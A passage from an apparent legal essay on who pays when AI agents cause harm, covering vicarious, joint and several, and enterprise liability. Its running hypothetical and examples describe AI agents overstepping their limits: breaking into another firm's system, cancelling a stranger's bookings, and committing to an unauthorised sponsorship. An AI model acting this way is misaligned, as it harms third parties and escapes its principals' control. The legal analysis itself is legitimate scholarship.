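The Restatement's definition of agency covers only persons and requires the agent's consent. One of its comments treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. English law presents a similar obstacle, because vicarious liability requires a tort committed by a third party, and software cannot commit one. Lior replies that agency requires no formalities and that the system's role can stand in for its consent. A court that agreed with her would be changing the law, since the existing definition excludes software.

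Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts could treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attribute their conduct to human principals without deciding whether the systems are persons. They reason that judges already infer intent from conduct and attribute employees' intentions to corporations, which have no minds, so intent in law has never been simply a report of what someone was thinking.

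Negligence law gives them some support. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer's badly built hayrick caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. The court held him to the standard of a prudent man, so he could not escape liability by showing that he had used his own best judgment. But a corporation is a legal person, and it acts through people who can commit torts themselves. Even if an AI system's conduct were attributed to the broker, a court would still need a reason to call it wrongful.

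*Law-Following AI* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Legal personhood usually includes both. A company, for example, has to obey the law and can also own property and sue. Under the proposal, an agent that broke into a computer system would have violated its own legal duty, and a court could then decide which person is responsible for the violation.

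Their main aim is to get companies to design agents that refuse to break the law, and compensation is secondary. The idea works well for clear prohibitions, such as bans on fraud or hacking. It helps less with a duty to take reasonable care, because someone must still decide what counts as reasonable care by a machine.

### What "agent" means in *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action in a federal court in California, Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that the algorithms in Workday's screening software, which employers use to assess applicants, discriminated against them on grounds including race, age and disability. The case can look like a decision that AI systems are agents in law.

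According to the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace, Mobley claims that Workday was an "agent" of his prospective employers, not a prospective employer itself, and in July 2024 the court let the case proceed on that theory. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that the company recruited candidates.

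The agent in *Mobley* is therefore Workday itself, a company that stood in for the employers. Workday is a legal person with its own money, and the software is only its means of doing the work. The applicants want the agent to pay for its own wrong, whereas *respondeat superior* makes a principal pay for its agent's wrong.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent must depend on the liability of its customers. Her ruling of June 22, 2026, under California's employment discrimination law, relied on the California Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for the regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf.

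The age discrimination claim has the largest reach. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for it to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group that may include millions of applicants. Workday then argued, HR Dive reports, that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect applicants against *disparate impact*, the disproportionate harm that a neutral-looking practice does to one group, but Lin disagreed. In the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, dated July 6, 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately. She has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

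*Mobley* might lead a court to look closely at an integrator that takes over part of its customers' work. But the theory depends on discrimination statutes that also cover an employer's agents, and the hospital has no comparable statute to rely on.

### When has a machine been careless?

Ramakrishnan finds it fairly easy to say that an AI system has committed the equivalent of an intentional tort. A model that hires a hitman is pursuing an end, and in his view that is enough for intention, whether or not the model is conscious. Carelessness is harder to establish because some models weigh risks badly, but others produce medical diagnoses without any reasoning that a court could examine.

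One solution is to compare the model's error rate with that of people who do the same work. Ramakrishnan's *baseline problem* is that there is often no sensible rate to compare it with. If nearly all doctors come to use the same diagnostic model, its error rate becomes the profession's, and the model can never count as negligent. If a general-purpose AI assistant that runs a house malfunctions and the house burns down, no human occupation is a natural comparison. A court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but it would have to choose between those with the same design, computing power or task, and decide whether to include the tools that an integrator had added.

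He also argues that it is a mistake to examine whether the model took care. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made up the answer, a court might call the model negligent. If it took the answer from a database its developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, even though the developer was careless in choosing the database. A victim could still sue that developer for negligence, so the example shows only that vicarious liability cannot replace negligence.

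Ramakrishnan's point about incentives applies even if victims can use both. A developer worried about misuse can train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or verify users' identities and give approved users a more compliant model. If the developer is liable for its model's "negligence", it has a reason to prefer training, even where identity checks would prevent more harm.

The best reply to the baseline problem is to judge the AI system's specific act rather than its average performance. A court would decide whether a reasonable person doing the same job would have done what the system did. Suppose that doctors miss four tumours in every hundred and a model misses two. The model would not be negligent if judged by its error rate, but it would be negligent under this test if it missed a tumour that any competent doctor would have seen.

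An expert group advising the European Commission recommended something close to this in 2019. Operators would be liable for autonomous technology as they are for human helpers, and courts would apply the human standard until the technology outperformed people. Courts would then compare it with other available technology, and would again face Ramakrishnan's questions about the right comparison. The human standard also has a drawback, because a hospital that adopted the better model in the example would pay for the model's unusual mistakes even if fewer patients came to harm overall. The standard works best for jobs that people already do and that have familiar limits, such as booking deliveries.

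### An employee with nothing to lose

A human employee who commits a tort is personally liable for it, and the employer can sometimes recover from the employee what it has paid in damages. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover from a lorry driver who had injured a colleague. Such claims are rare, and they are impossible against an AI agent because it owns nothing.

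An AI agent's inability to pay damages hardly matters for compensation. Few employees could pay $10 million either, and Lior is right that employers are held liable partly for that reason. The difference between an agent and an employee matters more for deterrence. A human scheduler who broke into another firm's system would risk dismissal, a lawsuit and possibly prison. These penalties don't deter software, so the law can influence an agent only through the people who build and run it.

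Some have suggested making the agent a legal person with a fund of its own. A distant precedent is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master could let a slave manage. People who did business with the slave could often claim against the master up to the fund's value. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, under which the robots would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

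How much such a fund helps victims depends on its size and on whether the companies behind the agent remain liable. If the broker could make its scheduling agent a legal person, give it $100,000 and owe nothing more, the hospital and the patients would go without $9.9 million in compensation.

Companies have divided their businesses in this way before. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had spread his cabs across ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that the corporation's lack of assets was not enough by itself to make the owner personally liable to an injured pedestrian. If the companies behind an agent remain liable, a dedicated fund can only help victims, but an insurance policy would provide the same money without making software a legal person.

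### The broker as employer

Under existing law, the hospital and the patients would probably fail against the broker on this ground. The scheduling agent is not a person, so there is no employee's tort for which the broker could be liable. The contractor is a person and may have been careless, but it runs its own business, so under the reasoning in *Barclays* the broker is not liable for the contractor's mistakes. The contractor is liable for its own staff, so if one of them carelessly ignored a warning, the victims could collect the contractor's $0.5 million.

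Suppose instead that a court accepted the analogy and treated the broker as the agent's employer. The agent has no business of its own. Unlike the doctor in *Barclays*, it charges no fee, carries no insurance and has no other clients. It cancelled the haulier's bookings while trying to find slots for the broker's customers, which makes *Limpus* a close precedent. A human scheduler who did the same would have wronged the haulier and been careless towards anyone whose goods were likely to be on the lorries. The broker would then owe the hospital and the patients $10 million, even if all its staff had been careful, but it could pay only $1 million. If the court instead treated the contractor as the employer, because it supervised the agent daily, the victims would collect half as much.

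The haulier might gain more from the analogy than the hospital would. Ramakrishnan describes a "remedial black hole" in negligence law, where a stranger defrauded by a model may have no claim even against a careless developer because the loss is purely economic. Intentional torts, however, do protect financial interests. A person who deliberately wrecks another firm's bookings may be liable for interfering with its contracts. If a court treated the agent's conduct in the same way, the haulier could recover its lost income from the broker.

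Ramakrishnan regards this as the one significant advantage of vicarious liability. He would still rather extend negligence to cover models that behave like human wrongdoers, because that would also reach careless testing firms and data suppliers, which no one would consider employers.

Only a ruling that the developer was the agent's employer would get the hospital and the patients paid in full. Lior's emphasis on control gives them an argument for this, especially if the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor it and shut it off. But the agent was finding delivery slots for the broker's customers, so it is hard to say it was working for the developer. Ramakrishnan compares a developer whose model has passed to someone else to a charity that gives a young person job training and is not liable for what the trainee later does while working for somebody else. An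 English court also could not hold the developer liable simply because it can pay, since the UK Supreme Court ruled out that reasoning in *BXB*.

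## Which operator pays when several stand behind the same agent?

The scheduling agent did the broker's work under the contractor's supervision, with tools that the integrator supplied and a model that the developer may still have been hosting. Human workers have long been in similar positions, because businesses hire out labourers, drivers and machines to one another. In 1826, English judges were already arguing about who was liable for a hired coachman's negligence. The rules they developed determine which business is liable for a worker's torts, and occasionally make two businesses liable. Since software cannot commit a tort, these rules apply to AI agents only by analogy.

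### Workers who answer to two businesses

In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores. The stevedores told the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, and his careless driving injured a man. The House of Lords held the board liable, even though the hire contract described the driver as the stevedores' servant. An employer who lends out a worker can avoid liability only by showing that control over how the work is done has passed to the borrower, which is hard to prove.

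American courts also look at control. The notes to *CACI No. 3706*, California's jury instruction on lent workers, state that the borrower is solely liable if the lender gives up all right of control. North Carolina's instruction, in the UNC School of Government's *Agency* (2023), treats the hire of a valuable machine with its operator as a sign that the lender is still the employer. A developer that hosts its model is in much the same position as the crane's owner, because it keeps the expensive machinery and can update it or shut it off, while the broker only tells the agent what to find.

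If only one business can be liable, the victim needs that business to be able to pay. The Law Gazette's *Bounced into liability* describes *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), in which a security company supplied a nightclub with a bouncer who badly injured a man outside. The security company went into liquidation. The Court of Appeal held the club liable because it had controlled how the bouncer did his job.

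Three months earlier, the same court had rejected the assumption that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a worker's actions. In *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* (2005), a company called Darwell was installing air conditioning in a factory with a fitter and a fitter's mate from a labour supplier, CAT. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the mate took orders from CAT's fitter, while a supervisor working for Darwell oversaw them both. When the fitter sent him to fetch some parts, the mate took a short cut back through the ducting and set off the sprinklers, which flooded the factory. The court held both Darwell and CAT vicariously liable and made each contribute half.

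Lord Justice May asked who was entitled, and in theory obliged, to control the mate's act so as to prevent it. Lord Justice Rix instead asked whether the mate was so much a part of both businesses that it was just to hold both liable for his act. The UK Supreme Court preferred Lord Justice Rix's approach in 2012.

Under May's test, the strongest candidates in the running case are the contractor, which could have stopped the agent, and the integrator, which could have withheld the agent's permissions. Together they can pay $5.5 million. Rix's test points to the broker, since finding slots is the service it sells, and perhaps to the integrator, whose product is the agent. Those two can pay $6 million together. A developer that hosts the model may also have been able to stop the agent, but a court would have to find that it was obliged to watch one customer's bookings.

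Later decisions have kept dual liability narrow. In *Biffa Waste Services Ltd and Another v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese Gmbh* (2008), a subcontractor's welders started a fire. Estates Gazette reports that the welders were skilled, used their own equipment and had their own foreman on site. The Court of Appeal held that the company that brought them in was not vicariously liable, because "supervision is not control". The contractor in the running case does little except supervise.

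May also thought dual vicarious liability most unlikely if one of the businesses was itself at fault, and redundant if both were, because a careless business is liable in its own right. Dual vicarious liability therefore helps victims most when they cannot show that any of the businesses was careless.

American law has a similar doctrine. In *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc* (2010), the Arizona Supreme Court quoted a Restatement comment under which the lender, the borrower "or both" may be liable. For contractors who work under military control, Figura prefers joint liability because the borrowed-employee rule is based mainly on who gave orders on the spot and leaves out the oversight that the lender kept.

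The analogy fits less well when a developer has many customers, because a crane driver works for one hirer at a time, while a model can serve thousands of businesses at once. If the developer counted as the lending employer, it would be liable for its model's conduct in all of them, and a court might hesitate to go that far without legislation.

### Agents that create other agents

Some agents can create other agents to handle parts of a task. Suppose the scheduling agent creates a helper to search for slots, and the helper enters the haulier's system.

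When a human agent appoints a subagent, liability for the subagent's acts depends on whether the agent had authority to appoint one. Under *Ca. Civ. Code § 2351*, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal directly, and the first agent is not responsible to outsiders for what the subagent does. If the first agent lacked that authority, the preceding section makes the first agent the subagent's principal and relieves the original principal of liability for the subagent.

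If courts applied that rule to software, and the broker had never authorised the scheduling agent to create helpers, the hospital could claim only against a program that owns nothing. Kleinberger (2011) notes in a textbook that agency law does not count software as an agent, so courts can avoid this result by treating both programs as tools of the people who run them.

It may still be hard to trace the harm to a person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can say that the request was general and lawful. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map the causal links between the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use features of each system as evidence of human fault. Weak safeguards, for example, would suggest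 that their designers took too little care. Mapping these links would require good records of which agent created which.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, rely on more familiar kinds of negligence. A business that carelessly picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then picks unsuitable helpers, the business may be liable for negligent supervision. They warn that nobody would have a reason to improve the helpers if liability were imposed only at the level of the coordinating agent. In the running case, a helper built on another company's model would add a fifth possible defendant. Gabison and Xian expect that when courts cannot separate the causes, they will make each party liable for the whole loss.

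### Duties that a business cannot hand over

Some duties stay with a business even if it hires an independent contractor. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside company. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a duty it could not delegate, because pupils were in its care and it had handed over part of its job of looking after them.

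The patients in the running case depend on the hospital in a similar way. If the hospital had let an outside firm's agent set their doses, it might have been liable for the firm's carelessness. But the hospital gave the scheduling agent no task, and neither the hospital nor its patients were in the broker's care.

English law also makes some businesses liable for the carelessness of contractors who do extremely hazardous work. In *Biffa*, the Court of Appeal confined this rule to exceptional work that remains hazardous despite any precautions, which would not cover booking deliveries. A legislature could create a non-delegable duty for businesses that use AI agents. The broker would then be liable for the contractor's carelessness as well as its own, but it would still have only $1 million to pay damages.

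### Sorting by control or by planning authority

In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on the liability of AI operators. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution used "operator" for two kinds of party, an idea that the University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI* (2020) traces to the law professor Christiane Wendehorst.

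A *frontend operator* has some control over a risk connected with the AI system's operation and benefits from that operation. A *backend operator* continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and an essential support service, so it also has some control over the risk. The broker is clearly a frontend operator, and the contractor probably is too if its fee counts as a benefit. An integrator would be a backend operator if it keeps maintaining the agent, but not if it left after building it.

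A developer that hosts and updates its model also fits the definition of a backend operator. However, the European Parliament excluded backend operators whose liability the EU's product liability directive already covered. The developer might therefore not have counted as an operator, and the hospital would then have had to prove a defect to recover damages from the only party able to pay in full.

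Operators would have been jointly and severally liable. For systems on a high-risk list, their liability would have been strict and backed by compulsory insurance up to set sums. For other systems, they would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault. An operator could have claimed contributions from the others only after the victim had received full compensation. Each operator's share would have depended on its control over the risk, and if one could not pay, the others would have covered the shortfall. The Commission instead proposed the AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

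Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, starts from the particular step that caused the harm. A court would examine the agent's log, a timestamped record of instructions, actions and approvals, to find out who held planning authority over that step. Yao distinguishes three main situations:

- **Tool use:** a person controls each step, and ordinary product liability law deals with any defect.
- **Joint planning:** in the form relevant here, a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao compares the agent with an independent contractor. Liability for dangerous means should fall mainly on the companies that gave the agent unconstrained powers, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved those means.
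- **Autonomous drift:** the agent pursues a new goal that nobody approved. Yao compares this with a *frolic*, an employee's departure from the job so complete that the employer is no longer liable, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had not authorised the sponsorship, although it was a means to his goal. Yao would ask why the companies behind the agent had let it make the commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

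In the running case, the agent presumably cancelled the haulier's slots to free them for the broker's customers, which would be joint planning with a badly chosen means. Because the cancellation affected a stranger, Yao would expect the agent to ask first. Whoever let it proceed without asking would be liable. That is most obviously the integrator, which could pay $5 million. If nothing in the log connected the cancellations to the broker's goal, Yao would classify them as drift, and the developer would owe the full $10 million. The hospital's lawyers would therefore have good reason to argue that the agent's conduct made no sense.

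The comparison with a contractor is the weakest part of Yao's framework. Someone injured by a human contractor can sue the contractor, but an AI agent has no assets. Contractor law does not normally make whoever equipped a contractor liable, so a court would need another ground, such as negligence or a design defect, to hold the companies liable. The companies most likely to be liable may also control the logs, although Yao would let courts hold missing records against them. Yao acknowledges that the framework does not ensure that the liable party can pay.

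Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a simpler system based on Britain's law on self-driving vehicles. It has five levels of autonomy, and liability moves from the user towards developers and integrators as the level rises.

Outsiders would be better protected under the Parliament's plan, which made every operator liable to the victim and considered each operator's control only when dividing the cost afterwards. Under Yao's framework, a victim who misreads the log may sue the wrong company. Yao's questions would be more useful for setting the companies' shares once the victim has been paid.

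### From shares of fault to dollars

Suppose a court finds all four parties careless and assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the integrator, 40% to the broker and 10% to the contractor. The hospital and the patients did nothing wrong.

Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. The developer pays $3 million and the integrator $2 million. The broker owes $4 million but can pay only $1 million, and the contractor can pay half of the $1 million it owes. The victims collect $6.5 million. (The three smaller firms' combined assets are also $6.5 million, but this is a coincidence.)

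Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect all $10 million from the developer. The developer can then bring *contribution* claims against the other three for their shares. It recovers $3.5 million from them, so it bears $6.5 million of the loss though it was only 30% at fault.

Some courts make all the solvent parties share the shortfall. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which the two solvent parties had 10% and 40% of the fault. The court divided the missing share in proportion to their fault rather than equally, so they bore 20% and 80% of the loss. Under this rule, the developer and the integrator in the running case would split the missing $3.5 million three to two.

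| Party | Share of fault | Several liability | Joint and several, developer bears shortfall | Joint and several, solvent parties share shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | $3 million | $6.5 million | $5.1 million |
| Integrator | 20% | $2 million | $2 million | $3.4 million |
| Deployer (the broker) | 40% | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Operator (the contractor) | 10% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
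| **Victims collect** | | **$6.5 million** | **$10 million** | **$10 million** |

Critics of joint and several liability object that a company with 1% of the fault may have to pay nearly all the damages. Its defenders reply that each careless party helped cause the whole loss, and that a careless company, rather than an injured patient, should bear the risk that the broker is insolvent.

Many American states have limited the rule. Some apply it only to defendants whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. Nobody in the running case reaches it, so the victims would again collect $6.5 million.

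Vicarious liability can push an employer over such a threshold, because the employer takes on the employee's share. In Pennsylvania, where the threshold is 60%, the jury in *Spencer v. Johnson* assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total made the employer liable for the whole award. If a court treated the contractor as the broker's employee, the broker's share would rise to 50%. That might make the broker liable for the whole award in some states, but the victims would gain nothing, because the broker still has only $1 million.

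Lawmakers have begun to write rules for dividing liability when AI causes harm. In certain discrimination cases, a 2026 Colorado law divides it between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The EU's new product liability directive lets victims hold companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is responsible for the harm.

### Indemnities and open-weight models

Companies can agree in advance who will ultimately bear a loss. In an *indemnity* clause, one party promises to reimburse another for certain claims. After *Viasystems*, Pinsent Masons recommended that companies consider such clauses if they outsource work but stay involved in how it is done. Clark Hill's *The Borrowed Servant Rule* warns building contractors that staffing agencies' standard forms usually give the contractor control of a hired worker but rarely indemnify the contractor for the worker's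 negligence.

Indemnities tend to favour the stronger negotiator. Interface argues that unequal bargaining power often leaves companies further down the AI supply chain with an unfair share of the legal burden. Suppose the integrator had to promise to reimburse the developer for all claims involving its agents. Under several liability, the developer would pay the victims $3 million and recover all of it from the integrator. The integrator would spend its entire $5 million, and the developer would end up paying nothing for its 30% of the fault.

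Under joint and several liability, the developer would pay $10 million and recover $5 million from the integrator, $1 million from the broker and $0.5 million from the contractor. It would bear the remaining $3.5 million, compared with $6.5 million without the indemnity. The indemnity would not change what the victims collect under either rule, because it does not bind them.

Courts generally require clear contract wording before they make one company pay for another's carelessness. The European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether EU law should prevent businesses from excluding liability by contract. Gabison and Xian favour dividing the risk by contract once the law has made clear who is initially liable. But the integrator's contractual promise to cover the whole loss is worth no more than $5 million.

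Some developers publish their model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer and the deployer may never negotiate, and their only agreement is usually a standard licence, which often disclaims liability. Meta's licence for Llama 3 also requires users to indemnify Meta against other people's claims arising from their use of the model. The hospital has not accepted any such licence, so it could still sue the developer in negligence.

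That claim may be difficult because the developer of an open-weight model generally cannot monitor it or shut it off once someone has downloaded it. The developer would not be a backend operator under the Parliament's definition, which requires continuing involvement. Claims would shift toward whoever adapted the model. The AI LEAD Act, a proposed American product liability law, would treat a deployer that substantially modified a system as a developer. If the original developer owed nothing, the victims in the running case could collect at most $6.5 million, even under joint and several liability.

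### What jurors do with the agent's share

In American trials, a jury usually sets the percentages of fault. Some jurors may want to assign a share to the agent, which cannot pay. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested where that share goes when jurors learn that they cannot blame the AI system.

They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Of the 398 resulting records, 389 passed a comprehension check. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its "deployer". Here the deployer was the company supplying the system, a role closer to the integrator's or developer's in the running case. Participants then divided the fault again after learning that the AI system was not a legal person and could bear none of it.

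Of the 190 participants who passed the check in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. They did so more often when the supplier had also contributed to the harm. The AI system received some of the fault in 37% of records in the data-loss case and 10% in the weight-loss case.

In 71 of the 97 records where the AI system had received some blame (73%), the victim, the user or both absorbed part of its share once it was removed, so the supplier did not take all of it. Much of this was rescaling, with the remaining shares growing in proportion. One participant began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the supplier, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system, and ended with 12% for the victim, 47% for the supplier and 41% for the user. Another began with the same figures but ended with 25%, 30% and 45%, so the supplier's share fell. After allowing for rescaling, Nguyen and colleagues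 found that blame had shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 records (27%).

In the running case, the contractor already cannot pay its full share, so under several liability the victims lose $100,000 for each percentage point of fault that shifts from the developer to the contractor. Joint and several liability prevents this loss as long as the developer remains partly at fault. It does not prevent the loss if fault shifts to the hospital, because courts normally deduct a victim's own share of the fault from the award. In 23 of the 97 records, the blame shifted only to the victim.

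Jurors might also adjust their findings to avoid a harsh legal cut-off. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes nothing if it is not at fault but may have to pay $10 million if it is 1% at fault. That one percentage point is worth $3.5 million to the victims. A few American states have an even harsher cut-off for victims, who lose their whole claim if they bear any fault.

The last stage of the experiment involved four rules: joint and several liability for any fault, the same rule with a 51% threshold, a bar on claims by victims with any fault, and a bar on claims by victims with at least 50% of the fault. Two-thirds of the participants learned of a rule with a cut-off, and the rest learned only of rules without one. A live calculator showed them how much each defendant might have to pay.

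None of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the cut-off by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 records crossed a cut-off after participants learned of it, nine of them in the victim's favour. None of the participants who explained a change mentioned the money. One reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated almost the same explanation. Another raised the supplier's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming a fact that was not in the case.

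The result for ordinary joint and several liability is the most informative. In 88% of the relevant records, participants had found no fault by the supplier before they learned of the rule, so they could have invented some afterward. The estimated effect was only 0.6 points, although the interval ran from −6.4 to 7.5. The evidence on the other cut-offs is weaker because fewer participants began close to them. Unlike the participants, real jurors deliberate together, and they may not know how their percentages translate into dollars.

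Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They note that Nevada and Oregon already apply joint and several liability to some kinds of pollution, as an exception to their usual rules. Their results give some reason to think that jurors would not often invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. They accept that the rule could slow innovation by small companies, which might have to pay for the carelessness of others.

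## Should a business pay for every harm typical of its activity?

Rules for dividing a loss matter only after a court has found somebody liable. If all four parties in the running case were careful, and no court will treat software as an employee, the hospital and the patients bear the whole $10 million. *Enterprise liability*, which does not require fault, would give them a claim against a business whose activity typically causes such losses.

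Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has defended the principle for decades. *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (Keating, 2001) bases the principle on the claims that an activity should bear the costs of the accidents characteristic of it, and that the people who benefit from the activity should share those costs. The broker, for example, would pay the victims and gradually recover the money by charging its customers higher prices.

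*Lubin v. Iowa City* (1964) shows how liability for an activity's typical harms differs from related rules. The city left its cast-iron water mains in the ground until they burst, because regular inspection and replacement would have cost more. The court made the city pay for the damage from one burst without proof of negligence. Vicarious liability would have required a wrong by an employee, and there was none. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would have required an unusual hazard, but supplying water is an everyday service. The court reasoned that the customers who benefited from cheaper water should share the cost of the flood damage.

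*Lubin* is unusual because courts have mostly used enterprise liability as a reason to read other rules broadly. Keating wrote his article partly to complain that a draft restatement of American tort law had left the principle out. In most courts today, the hospital could not rely on enterprise liability without a new statute or a judge willing to extend the law.

### From a bottle to a drydock

The idea that a business should pay for every harm typical of its activity came from the workers' compensation laws of the early twentieth century, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. In 1923 the legal scholar Young B. Smith argued that the same reasoning applied to injured strangers, because an employer can insure against a pedestrian's broken leg as well as a worker's and add the premium to its prices.

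In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the California Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $2,900 to Gladys Escola, a waitress whose hand was badly cut when a bottle burst as she was putting it in a refrigerator. Workers' compensation had paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical bills and lost wages, according to an essay on the case, also titled *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*. She could not say what the bottler had done wrong, but the court ruled in her favor because well-made bottles do not normally explode when handled carefully.

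Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to hold manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate hazards that the public cannot. It can also insure against an injury that may be an "overwhelming misfortune" for one person, and spread the cost among its customers. He also thought that juries were already imposing something close to strict liability by inferring negligence from very little evidence, and that courts should impose strict liability openly.

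No other judge joined Traynor, but from the mid-1960s American states quickly adopted strict liability for defective products. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* reports that the legal historian George Priest traced this change to a consensus among leading scholars in favour of enterprise liability. The rule the states adopted was narrower than that theory because, as in Traynor's version, a victim still had to prove a defect.

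*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) applied the idea to employment. A Coast Guard ship was in a private drydock for repairs when a sailor named Lane, returning drunk one night, turned the wheels that controlled the dock's valves, for no apparent reason. Water flooded the tanks on one side, the ship slid off its blocks and part of the dock sank. Lane had not been trying to serve the Coast Guard, so his employer would probably have escaped liability under the traditional test.

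Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable anyway. He doubted the trial judge's argument that liability would encourage the Coast Guard to prevent such accidents. The drydock's owner could have locked the valves, as most modern drydocks did, and that would have worked better than screening sailors. Friendly relied instead on fairness, holding that a business cannot justly disclaim accidents "characteristic of its activities".

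In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada developed this into a more detailed test. A charity that ran homes for troubled children hired a man after checking on him and being told he was suitable. He was a paedophile and abused children in its care. The court held the charity liable because it had its staff act as parents, including bathing the children and putting them to bed, which materially increased the risk of abuse. An employer is not liable merely because a wrong happens at work. If a security guard commits arson for amusement, making the employer pay would turn it into an "involuntary insurer".

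Lane and the charity's employee had both committed wrongs, so these were still vicarious liability cases. The theory of enterprise liability only determined how far an employer's responsibility extended. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi pointed out in 1961 that the theory could not explain why employers generally pay only for faulty conduct by their staff. If courts dropped the fault requirement, the hospital would no longer need to show that software can commit a tort.

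### Fairness, spreading and deterrence

Keating relies mainly on fairness. Some accidents happen however careful businesses are, and negligence law leaves the cost of those accidents with the people they harm. *Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 2023) describes most accidental harm in industrial societies as a predictable by-product of ordinary productive activity. Those who profit from the activity can expect such harm over the years, even if they cannot say who will suffer it. The broker uses its agent to save labour and win customers, while the hospital gets none of that benefit and had no say in the decision.

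Loss spreading is a separate argument for making the developer pay. If the developer had a million business customers, it could recover $10 million by charging each $10. The hospital could also spread its loss by insuring its medicines, but hospitals would then pay the premiums, and Keating objects that this spreads the cost among people unconnected with the activity. He has to require that connection because spreading alone would justify charging any large company for accidents it had nothing to do with.

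The cases give the least support to the claim that liability deters harm. Iowa City was already taking every precaution that made economic sense, and Friendly thought liability might even discourage the better precaution in *Bushey*. Judge Richard Posner, who would confine strict liability to cases where it might reduce accidents, would probably have decided *Bushey* the other way.

Keating replies that a company usually knows its own risks better than a judge or jury, so making it pay may lead it to find precautions that no court would have identified. This argument is more persuasive for AI developers than for water suppliers, because outsiders find it hard to judge how a company should train a model. Calabresi added that if strangers bear the cost of a service's accidents, the service sells for less than its true cost and people buy too much of it.

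### What counts as a characteristic risk?

A risk is characteristic of an activity if the activity tends to cause that kind of harm over time, despite reasonable care, and more often than everyday life does. In *Bushey*, Friendly wrote that the government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking. Any customer might have started that fire, but only someone with business at the drydock was likely to be near its valves at night.

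This test is looser than foreseeability in negligence. The victim only has to show that the event belongs to a broad class of harm that comes with the business, not that a reasonable broker would have expected that particular event and guarded against it.

Suppose first that the scheduling agent misreads a height limit and books a lorry into a loading bay that is too low for it, and the lorry brings down part of the roof. Matching lorries to bays is a large part of a freight broker's work, and a broker that makes thousands of bookings will get some wrong. The broker would pay the warehouse's owner, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than human schedulers. A court would not need to decide what counts as reasonable care by a machine.

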